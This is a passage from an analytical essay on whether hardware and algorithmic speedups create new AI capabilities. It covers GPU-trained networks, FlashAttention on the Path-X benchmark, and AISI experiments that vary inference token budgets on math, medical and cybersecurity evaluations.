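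Training was 13 to 73 times as fast on a graphics processor as on an ordinary dual-core processor, and the largest networks gained the most. For a network with 45 million parameters, each million training examples took 29 minutes instead of 35 hours. Ten million examples would take about five hours instead of two weeks. Raina and colleagues report that training time for their four-layer network of roughly 100 million parameters fell from several weeks to about a day.

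A researcher could wait two weeks for one run, but trying a dozen settings would take nearly six months. A graphics processor could do the same work in two and a half days. The speedup may therefore have mattered most for experimenting, as with the researcher who could test 36 ideas a year instead of 12. Raina and colleagues measured only running time, so their experiments don't show whether the larger networks were any better at a useful task.

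Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) tested plain neural networks with many layers in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*. Researchers had largely given up on training such networks by backpropagation, the standard method, which adjusts each parameter according to its effect on the error. They had turned to more elaborate designs because extra layers did not seem to help. Cireşan and colleagues pointed out that this might be because plain deep networks did not work or because nobody had trained them for long enough.

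"Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition" describes five plain networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. A graphics card did the main calculations 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. The best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%, while the best earlier published method had an error rate of 0.39%. The last column of the table gives the estimated training time on an ordinary processor, which is 40 times the training time on the graphics card.

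| Parameters | Error | Training on a graphics card | Estimated training on an ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 0.49% | 23 hours | 39 days |
| 3.3 million | 0.46% | 44 hours | 74 days |
| 6.7 million | 0.41% | 67 hours | 111 days |
| 12.1 million | 0.35% | 115 hours | 191 days |

(The fifth network, with 8.9 million parameters in more but narrower layers, had an error rate of 0.44%.)

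Performance improved gradually, and the new record beat the old one by four digits in 10,000, but the evidence about plain deep networks changed abruptly. In 2010, anyone willing to leave a computer running for six months could have obtained that evidence without a graphics card. The argument that a longer run could have replaced the speedup is therefore correct about 2010, but it is much weaker for the late 1990s. Cireşan and colleagues say that processor cores were then at least 20 times slower, so the same training would have taken more than ten years on one of them.

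A cluster might have shortened that time, but they considered clusters hard to use because sending data between computers caused delays. Raina and colleagues pointed out that each small update to a network depends on the previous one, so it is difficult to give different updates to different machines. A graphics processor avoids much of this problem by dividing the work within each update among its cores.

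A less ambitious version of the result was possible much earlier. Networks of up to 12 million parameters got below 1% error in under two hours on the graphics card, which corresponds to about three days on an ordinary processor in 2010, or roughly two months in the late 1990s. A researcher at the time would also have needed enough memory and knowledge of what to try, including slightly distorting the training images in every round so that the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Cireşan and colleagues used such distortions for all five networks, so their results don't isolate the effect of training longer. The group later combined several networks, and *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reports that these committees outperformed every previously published method.

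Graphics processors became famous in AI through AlexNet, the 2012 network of Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. It had 60 million parameters and learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their entry in that year's ImageNet competition averaged the predictions of several networks. The right category was missing from its five guesses for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Training one network took five to six days on two graphics cards. If each card was 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor, training on one ordinary processor would have taken more than a year.

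But AlexNet also benefited from other recent changes. ImageNet supplied 1.2 million labelled photographs for training, far more than earlier collections had. Krizhevsky and colleagues also used a simpler type of artificial neuron that learned several times faster, and a technique called dropout, which makes networks less likely to memorise their training data. The gap of eleven percentage points is the combined effect of all these things, so we can't tell from it how a similar network would have done with a tenth as much computation for training.

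### A thousand machines, then three

At about the same time, two groups trained similar networks for the same purpose on very different hardware, so comparing them is close to a natural experiment on the more-compute reply. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) asked whether a network could learn to detect faces without labels marking which images contained them. Earlier networks of this kind had mostly learned to detect simple features such as edges. Le and colleagues suspected this was partly because researchers shrank their networks and datasets to keep training times practical.

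Le and colleagues used 1,000 of Google's machines, with 16,000 processor cores, for three days. The network had a billion parameters and learned from ten million still images from YouTube videos. They then tested how well each artificial neuron's response separated faces from other objects. The best neuron classified 81.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face" and 74% for the best of 100,000 simple filters. When they retrained the network without images that contained detectable faces, the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%.

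Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, repeated the experiment at Stanford on three machines with four graphics processors each. ("COTS" means commodity off-the-shelf.) They then trained a much larger network on 16 such machines.

| | Le and colleagues | Coates and colleagues | Coates and colleagues, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,000 | 3 | 16 |
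| Processors | 16,000 ordinary cores | 12 graphics processors | 64 graphics processors |
| Training time | 3 days | about 2 days | about 3 days |
| Parameters | 1 billion | 1.8 billion | 11.2 billion |
| Best neuron's accuracy on faces | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |

Google used about 3,000 machine-days and Stanford about six, a ratio of 500. That ratio depends on the speed of each graphics processor, the use of four in each Stanford machine, and the fast network connecting the machines. Coates and colleagues calculated that copying a large network's parameters between machines over an ordinary connection would take at least eight seconds, while a graphics processor needed only milliseconds to process a training image. Without the fast network, the graphics processors would have been idle most of the time.

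The more-compute reply is right for Google, which had enough machines to train the network before anyone had a cheap way to do it, and got the result first. Coates and colleagues point out that 1,000 machines were probably out of reach for most other researchers. The cheaper method let those researchers do what Google could already do, which is the access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe.

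Besides paying for the extra compute, Google had to write software that could use it. The software split each copy of the network across 169 machines and ran five copies on different parts of the data. The copies sent their updates to shared machines without waiting for one another, so one slow machine did not delay all the rest. This partly overcame the obstacle that had made clusters unattractive to Raina and to Cireşan, although it meant that some copies worked with slightly outdated parameters.

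The higher accuracy at Stanford does not show that graphics processors train better networks, because the two networks differed in size and in how their layers were connected, and Le's group trained all layers together while Coates's group trained them one after another. The larger Stanford network had six times as many parameters as the smaller one but was worse at detecting faces, upper bodies (74.5% against 80.2%) and cats (69.4% against 73.0%). Coates and colleagues could now train a network of that size but had not found a way to benefit from it.

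### Missing failures and missing controls

Historians write about ENIAC and AlexNet because they succeeded. Suppose 1,000 research groups each get a fiftyfold speedup, and 20 of them gain a new capability as a result. A collection of case histories might include all 20 and very few of the others, so a reader could easily conclude that large speedups usually create new capabilities, even though 98% of the speedups in this example did not. The failures described here, the three-level weather models and the 11-billion-parameter network, were recorded largely because they happened next to successes. Surveys that start from a list of technologies are a better guide to how often jumps occur than surveys that start from a list of breakthroughs.

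Even a complete collection of case histories would leave the cause of each success uncertain. In weather forecasting, better computers arrived together with Charney's equations and regular measurements of the upper air. For AlexNet, they arrived together with new training techniques and a large set of labelled photographs. Nobody can rerun the 2012 competition with the same network on slower chips. To isolate the effect of the speedup, a researcher has to keep the task, data and method the same and change only the available computation.

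The speedups in these cases were also large, mostly between 35 and 300 times. Only ENIAC was close enough to its deadline for a speedup of 1.5 to matter. With that speedup, it would have finished a 24-hour forecast in 16 hours, leaving eight hours to use the forecast. But its forecast of the January storm would still have been worse than predicting no change.

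## A controlled test: Transformers on the Path-X image task

FlashAttention avoids some of the problems of the historical cases because it changes how a chip computes attention but not the result. If a Transformer can do something new with it, the efficiency gain should be the only possible cause. Dao and colleagues reported that longer inputs had given Transformers "entirely new capabilities". Their evidence came from two image tasks, Path-X and Path-256, on which no earlier Transformer had done better than chance.

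### Following a path one pixel at a time

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2020) introduced Path-X in *Long Range Arena*, a set of tests for networks that read long inputs. Each image shows two circles and several dashed lines, and the network must decide whether one of the lines joins the circles. Guessing is right half the time.

The network receives the image as a single row of pixels, with no information about its two-dimensional layout. A Path-X image is 128 by 128 pixels, so the sequence is 16,384 pixels long, and vertically adjacent pixels are 128 positions apart. Path-256 uses images of 256 by 256 pixels, which produce sequences of 65,536 pixels.

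Tay and colleagues tested a standard Transformer and ten more efficient variants. The models scored between 67% and 77% on a small version of the puzzle, with images of 32 by 32 pixels. None scored above 50% on Path-X, which is the same puzzle with larger images.

### How much memory attention needs

At 16,384 steps, the standard attention program stores a table of pairs with about 268 million entries, which takes up 0.54 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. At 65,536 steps, the table takes up 8.6 gigabytes, as calculated earlier.

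These figures are for one image and one head, which is one of the parallel copies of the operation. A small network with four layers of eight heads has 32 tables per image, which take up 17 gigabytes on Path-X and 275 gigabytes on Path-256. Training needs even more memory, because the program processes many images at once and usually keeps their tables until it has worked out how to adjust the parameters.

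Dao and colleagues timed a single attention layer with eight heads, processing 16 inputs at a time, on a chip with 40 gigabytes of memory. The times include calculating the output and the backward calculation that training needs.

| Steps | Memory, standard | Memory, FlashAttention | Time, standard | Time, FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.2 GB | 0.2 GB | 8.3 ms | 2.6 ms |
| 4,096 | 17.0 GB | 0.8 GB | 124 ms | 37 ms |
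| 16,384 | does not fit | 3.3 GB | – | 587 ms |
| 65,536 | does not fit | 13.4 GB | – | 9,341 ms |

FlashAttention is about three times as fast at both sequence lengths where the standard program runs. The memory saving is about sixfold at 1,024 steps and twentyfold at 4,096, and it keeps growing with sequence length, so it is not a constant factor.

A constant-factor reduction in memory would have been enough for Path-X, though. By extrapolation from the table, the standard program would need 272 gigabytes at 16,384 steps, about seven times what the chip holds. A program that used a twentieth of the memory at every length would have fitted easily. At 65,536 steps, the standard program would need about 4,400 gigabytes, and even a twentieth of that is more than five times what the chip holds.

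### A score of 61.4%

A Transformer with FlashAttention scored 61.4% on Path-X but failed on Path-256. Dao and colleagues also tested a block-sparse version, which skips most blocks of the table in a fixed pattern and therefore only approximates attention. It scored 56.0% on Path-X and 63.1% on Path-256. The paths in Path-256 are relatively shorter, which helps explain the higher score on the larger images.

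A network could score 61.4% by correctly classifying 23% of the images and guessing at random on the rest. That score is clearly better than chance, but it hardly counts as a capability because nobody could rely on the network to follow a path.

Dao and colleagues changed the training as well as the input length, though they attribute the Path-X result "solely" to the longer input. They first trained the network on 64-by-64-pixel images for 200 epochs (passes through the training images), then stretched its information about positions to fit the larger Path-X images and trained it on those for another 200. A further 200 epochs added roughly four points, after which the network began to overfit, or fit peculiarities of the training images.

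Tay and colleagues had deliberately excluded such pretraining from their benchmark. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of FlashAttention from that of pretraining, since the earlier networks had neither.

### Was memory the obstacle?

Some Transformers needed little memory even before FlashAttention. In a test by Tay and colleagues on text of about 4,000 characters, two variants, Linformer and Performer, used about a tenth as much memory as the standard Transformer. Both beat it on the small version of the puzzle, scoring 76% and 77% against its 71%, yet they were at chance on Path-X. A shortage of memory can't explain their failure, though they only approximate attention and may have lost something that long paths require.

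It may not explain the standard Transformer's failure either. Dao and colleagues write that earlier Transformers either ran out of memory or scored at chance. But Tay and colleagues, whom they cite for this, describe every failure on Path-X, including the standard Transformer's, as a failure to learn. If that network did complete its training, Google had already run the computation in 2020, and the network still hadn't learned the task.

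FlashAttention and standard attention can be compared directly on shorter tasks, where the standard program fits in memory. Dao and colleagues trained Transformers on the five other tasks in the benchmark and found that FlashAttention made training 2.4 times as fast. Average accuracy was 59.8% with FlashAttention and 59.3% with standard attention, and both scored 72.7% on the small path puzzle. We should expect similar accuracy because both programs compute the same function.

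Speed was not essential for Path-X either. Markus Rabe and Charles Staats had already written an attention program that also avoids storing the full table, but it runs at about the standard speed or slightly slower. Dao and colleagues report that FlashAttention runs at two to four times the standard speed. A researcher could therefore have run the same experiment on the same chip with the older program, but it would have taken a few times as long.

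Even the standard program might have worked with smaller batches. The 272 gigabytes are for 16 images at once, and a single image would need about 17 gigabytes per layer. A training program can process images in turn and add up the adjustments before it changes any parameters. The more-compute reply is quite strong for Path-X, because several people could have run this computation before FlashAttention, and the time or chips required would have been far from prohibitive.

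### The same attention program with different training

Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) got much better results in *Never Train from Scratch* by changing the training. They first hid half the pixels in each Path-X training image and trained the network to fill them in, then trained it to answer the question about the circles. They call the first stage self-pretraining because it uses only the task's own images.

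A Transformer of the same size as in the original benchmark scored 87.7% after this training. It scored 88.1% when the first stage was predicting the next pixel instead. Amos and colleagues also tried a larger Transformer with rotary embeddings, which mark positions so that attention depends on the distance between steps. This model scored 84.7% without self-pretraining and 93.0% with it.

Amos and colleagues used FlashAttention for all of this, as Dao and colleagues had, so faster attention can't account for the improvement from 61.4% to around 88%. The two setups also differed in smaller ways, including how the network combined its results from all the steps before answering. Amos and colleagues report that the method of combining results mattered on Path-X after self-pretraining, but that without self-pretraining, no method they tried got the original Transformer above chance.

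The original Transformer also did badly when given as much compute as its pretrained counterpart. After two days of training from scratch on four graphics processors, it classified at most 52% of its training images correctly. A Transformer given one day of self-pretraining and one day of ordinary training classified at least 78% correctly. The network trained from scratch was presumably the one without rotary embeddings, since the one with them learned the task. Amos and colleagues cite this run as an example in which training error had stopped falling, so more time would probably not have helped.

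Amos and colleagues didn't use full attention in their Transformers on Path-X. To save computation, they divided the 16,384 steps into four blocks of 4,096 and compared each block only with itself and its neighbours. If the middle blocks have two neighbours each, that covers 10 of the 16 pairs of blocks. Information can still travel between distant parts of the image over several layers, but the network scored 93.0% without the comparison of all pixels that FlashAttention had made practical.

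### Networks without attention

An architecture called S4 solves Path-X without any attention table. It keeps a fixed-size list of numbers, which it updates at each pixel. If xₙ is the list after pixel n and uₙ is that pixel's value, then

xₙ = Axₙ₋₁ + Buₙ,

where A and B are tables of parameters. The output at each step is another weighted sum, Cxₙ. Because the updates are linear, a program can also calculate all the outputs together during training, with work that grows only slightly faster than the length of the input. S4 scores 96.4% on Path-X from scratch.

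Amos and colleagues also tested a diagonal linear RNN, a simplified version of S4 in which A only rescales each number in the list. It scored 50.0%, which is chance, when its parameters started at random values, and 92.3% when they started at values designed for long inputs. Both runs need the same memory and arithmetic per image, so neither can explain the difference in scores.

The table collects the main results.

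| Network | Training | Path-X | Path-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer and ten variants | From scratch | 50% at best | not reported |
| Transformer with FlashAttention | First on smaller images | 61.4% | failed |
| Transformer with block-sparse FlashAttention | First on smaller images | 56.0% | 63.1% |
| Transformer of the original size, local blocks | Self-pretraining | 87.7% to 88.1% | not reported |
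| Larger Transformer with rotary embeddings, local blocks | From scratch | 84.7% | infeasible |
| Larger Transformer with rotary embeddings, local blocks | Self-pretraining | 93.0% | infeasible |
| S4 | From scratch | 96.4% | 67.8% |
| S4 | Self-pretraining | 96.9% | 87.1% |

FlashAttention made it possible to train a Transformer with exact attention on sequences of 16,384 steps on an ordinary chip, and fast enough to make the experiment convenient. Most of the skill at following paths came from better training or a different architecture. Path-X therefore gives little support to the claim that a roughly threefold speedup produced a new capability.

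### Two meanings of a cross

Where the table says "infeasible", the original has a cross, which Amos and colleagues use for two different outcomes. In their table of networks of the original size, a cross means that the network scored at chance, but in the table that includes Path-256, it means that the run was computationally infeasible. A reader who applied the first meaning to Path-256 would conclude that pretrained Transformers can't learn the task, although the study didn't test them on it. Their 2025 summary still uses the cross in both senses.

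Dao and colleagues also mark plain FlashAttention with a cross on Path-256, but they don't say whether the network scored at chance or never finished training. Memory should not have been a problem, since the layer they measured needed only 13.4 gigabytes at that length. Time might have been, because at the measured speeds one chip would need about 27 days to compute the attention in four layers for every million images, compared with about four and a half hours for the block-sparse version.

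This makes Path-256 a poor example of a constant-factor speedup. At 65,536 steps, the block-sparse version is 146 times as fast as plain FlashAttention. When the number of steps quadruples, the block-sparse version takes only about four times as long, while plain FlashAttention takes sixteen times as long. The block-sparse version gives up exactness to get this slower growth in running time, and the slower growth, rather than a constant-factor speedup, may well have made the computation feasible.

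The Transformers with local blocks may have been much closer to the threshold. Amos and colleagues allowed them up to five days on four graphics processors for Path-X. Path-256 has 65,536 steps, so there would be 16 blocks and 46 pairs to compare instead of 10. Attention would take 4.6 times as much work per image, and the rest of the network about four times as much. If training on Path-X took the full five days, the same training on Path-256 would take roughly three weeks. A laboratory with five times as many chips could probably have done it in the original time by dividing the images among them. The published results don't show what score the Transformer would have got, though S4's 87.1% after self-pretraining suggests that the images contain enough information to learn from.

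### Is Path-X really about long inputs?

Later work mostly supports the view that unsuitable training and design, rather than a lack of compute, held Transformers back on these tests. Zimerman and Wolf (2024) report in *Viewing Transformers Through the Lens of Long Convolutions Layers* that small changes to attention considerably improve Transformers' scores on the benchmark. The changes encourage the network to give more weight to nearby steps and to vary those weights smoothly.

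Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*. They argue that Transformers did badly because they are very flexible and had too few training examples. With rotary embeddings and techniques such as training on altered copies of the images, their Transformers matched the best scores on the benchmark without separate pretraining.

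Miralles-González and colleagues also question whether the benchmark tests long-range connections at all. Tay and colleagues had found that a trained Transformer combined steps that were far apart on every task, but a network may use distant information without needing it. Miralles-González and colleagues therefore trained networks in which each layer could combine only steps within a small window. For judging whether film reviews were positive, a window of five characters gave 89.0% accuracy, compared with 90.4% for MEGA, the best architecture at the time.

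Their case is much weaker for paths. On the small version of the puzzle, a window of 31 steps scored 51.2%, barely above chance, and a window of 61 steps scored 72.3%, compared with 96.0% for MEGA. The wider window achieved less than half of MEGA's improvement over guessing. Six layers with a window of 61 let information travel at most 180 steps in either direction, less than six rows of a 32-by-32 image. Following a path seems to require longer connections than that. A network for Path-X therefore still needs an efficient way to process a long input, such as FlashAttention, local blocks or an architecture like S4.

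Researchers still rank new architectures on these tasks. For example, *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing* (2025) uses the benchmark to show that its changes to Mamba, a relative of S4, improve performance on long inputs. But a higher score may mean that the new design learns faster from few examples, so it is weak evidence that the older design lacked the ability.

### Longer inputs on ordinary text

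Dao and colleagues also tested longer inputs on ordinary text, where performance changed more gradually. They trained the language model GPT-2 small with FlashAttention at three input lengths. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Tokens of input | Perplexity | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 18.2 | 2.7 days |
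| 2,048 | 17.6 | 3.0 days |
| 4,096 | 17.5 | 3.6 days |

Training with 1,024 tokens took 4.7 days with Megatron-LM, a fast program that used standard attention, and gave the same perplexity of 18.2. FlashAttention let the researchers train on sequences four times as long and finish about a day earlier. Most of the improvement in perplexity came from the first doubling of sequence length.

Longer inputs brought larger gains in classifying long documents, but no sudden ones. For cases from the European Court of Human Rights, a score that penalizes both missed and false labels rose from 72.2 with 512 tokens to 80.7 with 8,192, then fell to 79.2 with 16,384. For hospital discharge summaries, it fell from 52.8 with 512 tokens to 50.7 with 1,024, then rose to 57.1 with 16,384.

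## Experiments that vary how much compute a model may spend

The networks on Path-X differed in training and design as well as in how much computation they could use. A cleaner test of the more-compute reply is to take one trained model and vary only how much computation it may use on each task. If the reply is right, a model that fails a task with little computation should succeed with more.

These experiments usually measure compute in tokens. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes, so processing ten times as many tokens takes the same model roughly ten times as much computation. A larger model performs more operations per token, so models of different sizes use different amounts of compute for the same number of tokens.

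### How AISI varied the budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, ran several experiments that varied how much compute a model could spend. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* covers 12 models and seven benchmarks, though AISI tested only two of the models on all seven. It gave five of the benchmarks, which cover programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, to six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. It tested ten models on 71 short cybersecurity tasks and five models on a 32-step cybersecurity exercise.

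The models could use between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the test. In the five main tests, they could submit an answer, receive either a verdict or only an acknowledgement, and try again. When an attempt grew too long for a model to process, the program replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary of it.

AISI let each attempt continue up to the cap and recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first submitted a right answer, instead of running separate attempts for each budget. An attempt that first succeeds after 3 million tokens counts as a success only at budgets of at least that size. Each successful attempt therefore has its own sharp threshold, but the capability curve (average success plotted against budget) can still rise smoothly.

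Cutting attempts short may understate what models can do with little compute, since a model that knew it had only 100,000 tokens might work differently from the start. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, raises this objection to similar curves from METR, which are made the same way.

The table compares the largest budget that evaluators typically use with the budget AISI allowed. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

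| Test | Typical budget | AISI's budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
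| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks small mostly because the benchmark's typical budget was already close to AISI's cap. All six models were still improving when they reached that cap. The average gain of 11.7 points on FrontierMath is uncertain because it amounts to only one or two extra tasks out of twelve, and the gains varied widely between models.

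On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the typical budget of 16,000 tokens, and a budget 600 times as large added almost nothing. The models had no tools for this test and no good way to check an answer about a patient. A programming mistake, by contrast, usually shows up when the program runs, and the model can use its remaining tokens to fix it. AISI does not rule out other explanations for the plateau, such as that the grading program may have failed to give better answers higher scores.

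### From 2.5 million tokens to 50 million

In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about six of the 71 short cybersecurity tasks (around 8%) needed a budget of at least 10 million tokens before any model could solve them, and some needed up to 50 million. No model completed the long exercise with less than 30 million tokens. AISI now estimates that the exercise would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, up from 14 in its earlier report.

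AISI also estimated the length of the longest cybersecurity task that the best models complete with 80% reliability, measured in hours of a skilled person's time. It was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. If task length grows as a power of the budget, these estimates imply an exponent of about 0.65, since 20 times the tokens gave tasks about 7 times as long (20^0.65 ≈ 7).

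Suppose a customer can pay for 2.5 million tokens per task and needs a model that reliably does ten-hour tasks of this kind. Tokens would have to become about 12 times cheaper, and the customer would then gain the capability without any change to the model, as the threshold argument predicts. A speedup of 1.5 times would only raise the feasible task length from 2 hours to 2.6, which is enough for a 2.5-hour task but not for a ten-hour one.

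The argument that people could buy more compute instead of waiting for a speedup is also very strong here. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which most organisations that wanted a result could have paid. Evaluators had kept their budgets low partly out of habit, because larger ones had rarely changed the scores of earlier models, and partly because they run so many attempts. At $10 each, five attempts at 71 tasks cost $3,550 per model.

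The March study found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model might score 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so a 1.5x speedup would add roughly 3 points. Average success rises steadily because each increase in the budget makes another small group of tasks solvable, as in the model where tasks vary widely in the computation they need.

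A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because longer tasks use more tokens. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had used to succeed with the time a skilled person would need. Token use grew as a power of that time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task twice as long took up to about twice as many tokens.

Greenblatt distinguishes this from paying more for the same amount of work. If a job is twice as big and costs twice as much, the model's cost is still the same fraction of what a person would charge. The reply that one can simply spend more on compute is most convincing for such jobs, because extra money buys extra work at a constant rate. Eventually each model's returns get worse, and Greenblatt suggests that in some easily checked fields, doubling the length of task a model can do might take eight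 times the compute. AISI's estimates of 2 and 14 hours imply about 2.9 times the compute per doubling.

### Older models on the same budgets

Suppose a new model differed from an old one only in using tokens s times as efficiently. If capability is plotted against the log of the token budget, the new model's curve would be the old curve shifted left by log s, and the old model could match any of the new model's results with s times the budget. Real curves would have to look roughly like this for the "more compute" reply, that an older model could match a newer one if given more compute, to hold across generations of models.

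*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* splits the progress between model generations into three parts: how many tasks a model can solve at all, how reliably it solves them, and how many tokens it needs. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six tests in this analysis and were more reliable on five. They used significantly fewer tokens on four, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. The advantage of newer models also grows with the token budget. Among models from the past year, AISI found that the length of tasks they could complete rose about 60% faster with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. These are averages, and on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test, newer models did worse than their predecessors.

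In the March study, AISI and the company Irregular found that larger budgets substantially helped both models released before November 2025 and models released during that month, though the older models gained less. In the later tests on short cybersecurity tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, including OpenAI's o3 from April 2025.

Some older models leveled off on other tasks. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving earlier than most later ones. On the long exercise, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plateaued at a low score before using 100 million tokens. No budget that AISI tried produced the result for these models on these tasks.

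Earlier results on the long exercise give some idea of how much compute an old model might need. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that with 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, which was available in August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased models' scores by up to 59%. If GPT-4o gained 59% of its original score, or one step, with every tenfold increase, it would need about eight such increases, or 10¹⁵ tokens per attempt, to match Opus 4.6's score at 10 million. That extrapolation is too long to be reliable, but it shows that extra compute can help a model very little even if the model keeps improving.

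Up to February 2026, no model completed more than 22 steps, even with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April, finished the exercise, but it would have run out of tokens before the end with a budget of 10 or 20 million. Completing the exercise therefore took both a better model and a large enough budget. Cheaper tokens alone would probably not have been enough in early 2026, but a few months later they could have let someone with a budget of 20 million tokens finish.

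Training seems to determine how many tokens a model can use well. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic probably built by training Sonnet 3.6 further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. At the same length of reasoning, Sonnet 3.7 scored only slightly higher on competition mathematics. Most of its improvement came from making good use of about 30 times as many tokens, and giving Sonnet 3.6 those extra tokens would not have produced the same result.

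A model may also stop improving near the largest amount of compute per task that it used in training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes models with this limit from models that keep improving well beyond it, and thinks the second kind is fairly recent. That would explain why larger budgets became so much more useful around November 2025.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

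A larger compute budget allows either one long attempt, which increases serial computation, or several independent attempts, which can run in parallel. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares the two approaches at the same total number of tokens, counting ten short attempts as a success if at least one is right.

| Test | One attempt with the whole budget | Ten attempts with a tenth each | Total budget at which ten attempts become better |
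|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23 to 30 million |

On the three tests in which a model works step by step with tools, a single attempt did better than several until the total budget reached millions of tokens. This fits the Serial Scaling Hypothesis, since a model repairing a program has to see the result of one change before it chooses the next. Another possible explanation is that ten attempts have to read the same files ten times, which leaves fewer tokens for solving the problem.

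Extra compute appears to help on HealthBench when it is spent on separate attempts. Ten attempts were much more likely than one to produce at least one good answer, while letting a single attempt run longer did almost nothing. But the grader identified the good answer using criteria that physicians had written, and someone with a medical question has no such grader. When AISI counted only a model's first or last submission, HealthBench scores fell more than scores on most other tests, because models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

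The most recent models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long attempt than with several shorter ones, even at 10 million tokens. But *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that AI agents' solutions to open-ended problems improve quickly at first, then more slowly, and eventually end up worse than if the agents had spent the same tokens on independent attempts. Human contestants on such problems made faster and faster progress.

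### Exchanging training for running

Developers can also choose between a better-trained model that computes little when it runs and a less-trained one that computes a lot. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much extra computation during play makes up for less training in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes by having them play against themselves. Before each move, a program used the network to search through possible continuations, and Jones varied the size of that search from 1 to 512 positions.

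In Jones's experiment on a 9-by-9 board, ten times more training could replace about 15 times more search. This exchange has limits, because a search can't be smaller than one position and each network's playing strength eventually levelled off as the search grew. At that rate, going from 1 position to 512 replaces about 200 times more training, so the experiment doesn't show whether search could replace a million times more training.

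The newer evidence on language models is less controlled. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, the best models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, and the best trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but these token counts differ by a factor of 14.

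The factor of 14 is not directly comparable to Jones's 15, because it counts tokens, and models with less training are usually smaller. If developers increase a model's size in proportion to the square root of its training compute, a common rule, the model with a tenth of the training compute needs about a third as many operations per token. Fourteen times as many tokens are then only four or five times as many operations. The models also came from different companies at different times, so their training differed in quality as well as quantity.

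OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b make a better comparison because OpenAI released them on the same day. The larger model was trained with nine times as much compute and scored higher on every test at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each extra token. But on tau2-bench, the smaller model gained at least as much per token as the larger one. So there is probably no single rate at which extra tokens can make up for less training compute on all tasks.

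For reinforcement learning, Ord estimates that ten times more training is worth only about three times more running compute. The estimate comes mainly from two charts that OpenAI published for its model o1. Multiplying the running compute by 100 raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while multiplying the reinforcement learning by 100 raised it from about 33% to 66%. (Ord also credits Jones with a rate of 1,000 times more running compute for 100 times less training. Jones's rate of 15 for each factor of ten gives 225.)

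Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord's estimate rests on a few points from charts whose original versions had no numbers on the compute axis, and that better training methods can make the slope much steeper. Epoch AI agrees that running compute is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve sometimes. But reinforcement learning has also let models do tasks that they could not do before with any amount of running compute, so for those tasks running compute cannot substitute for the training.

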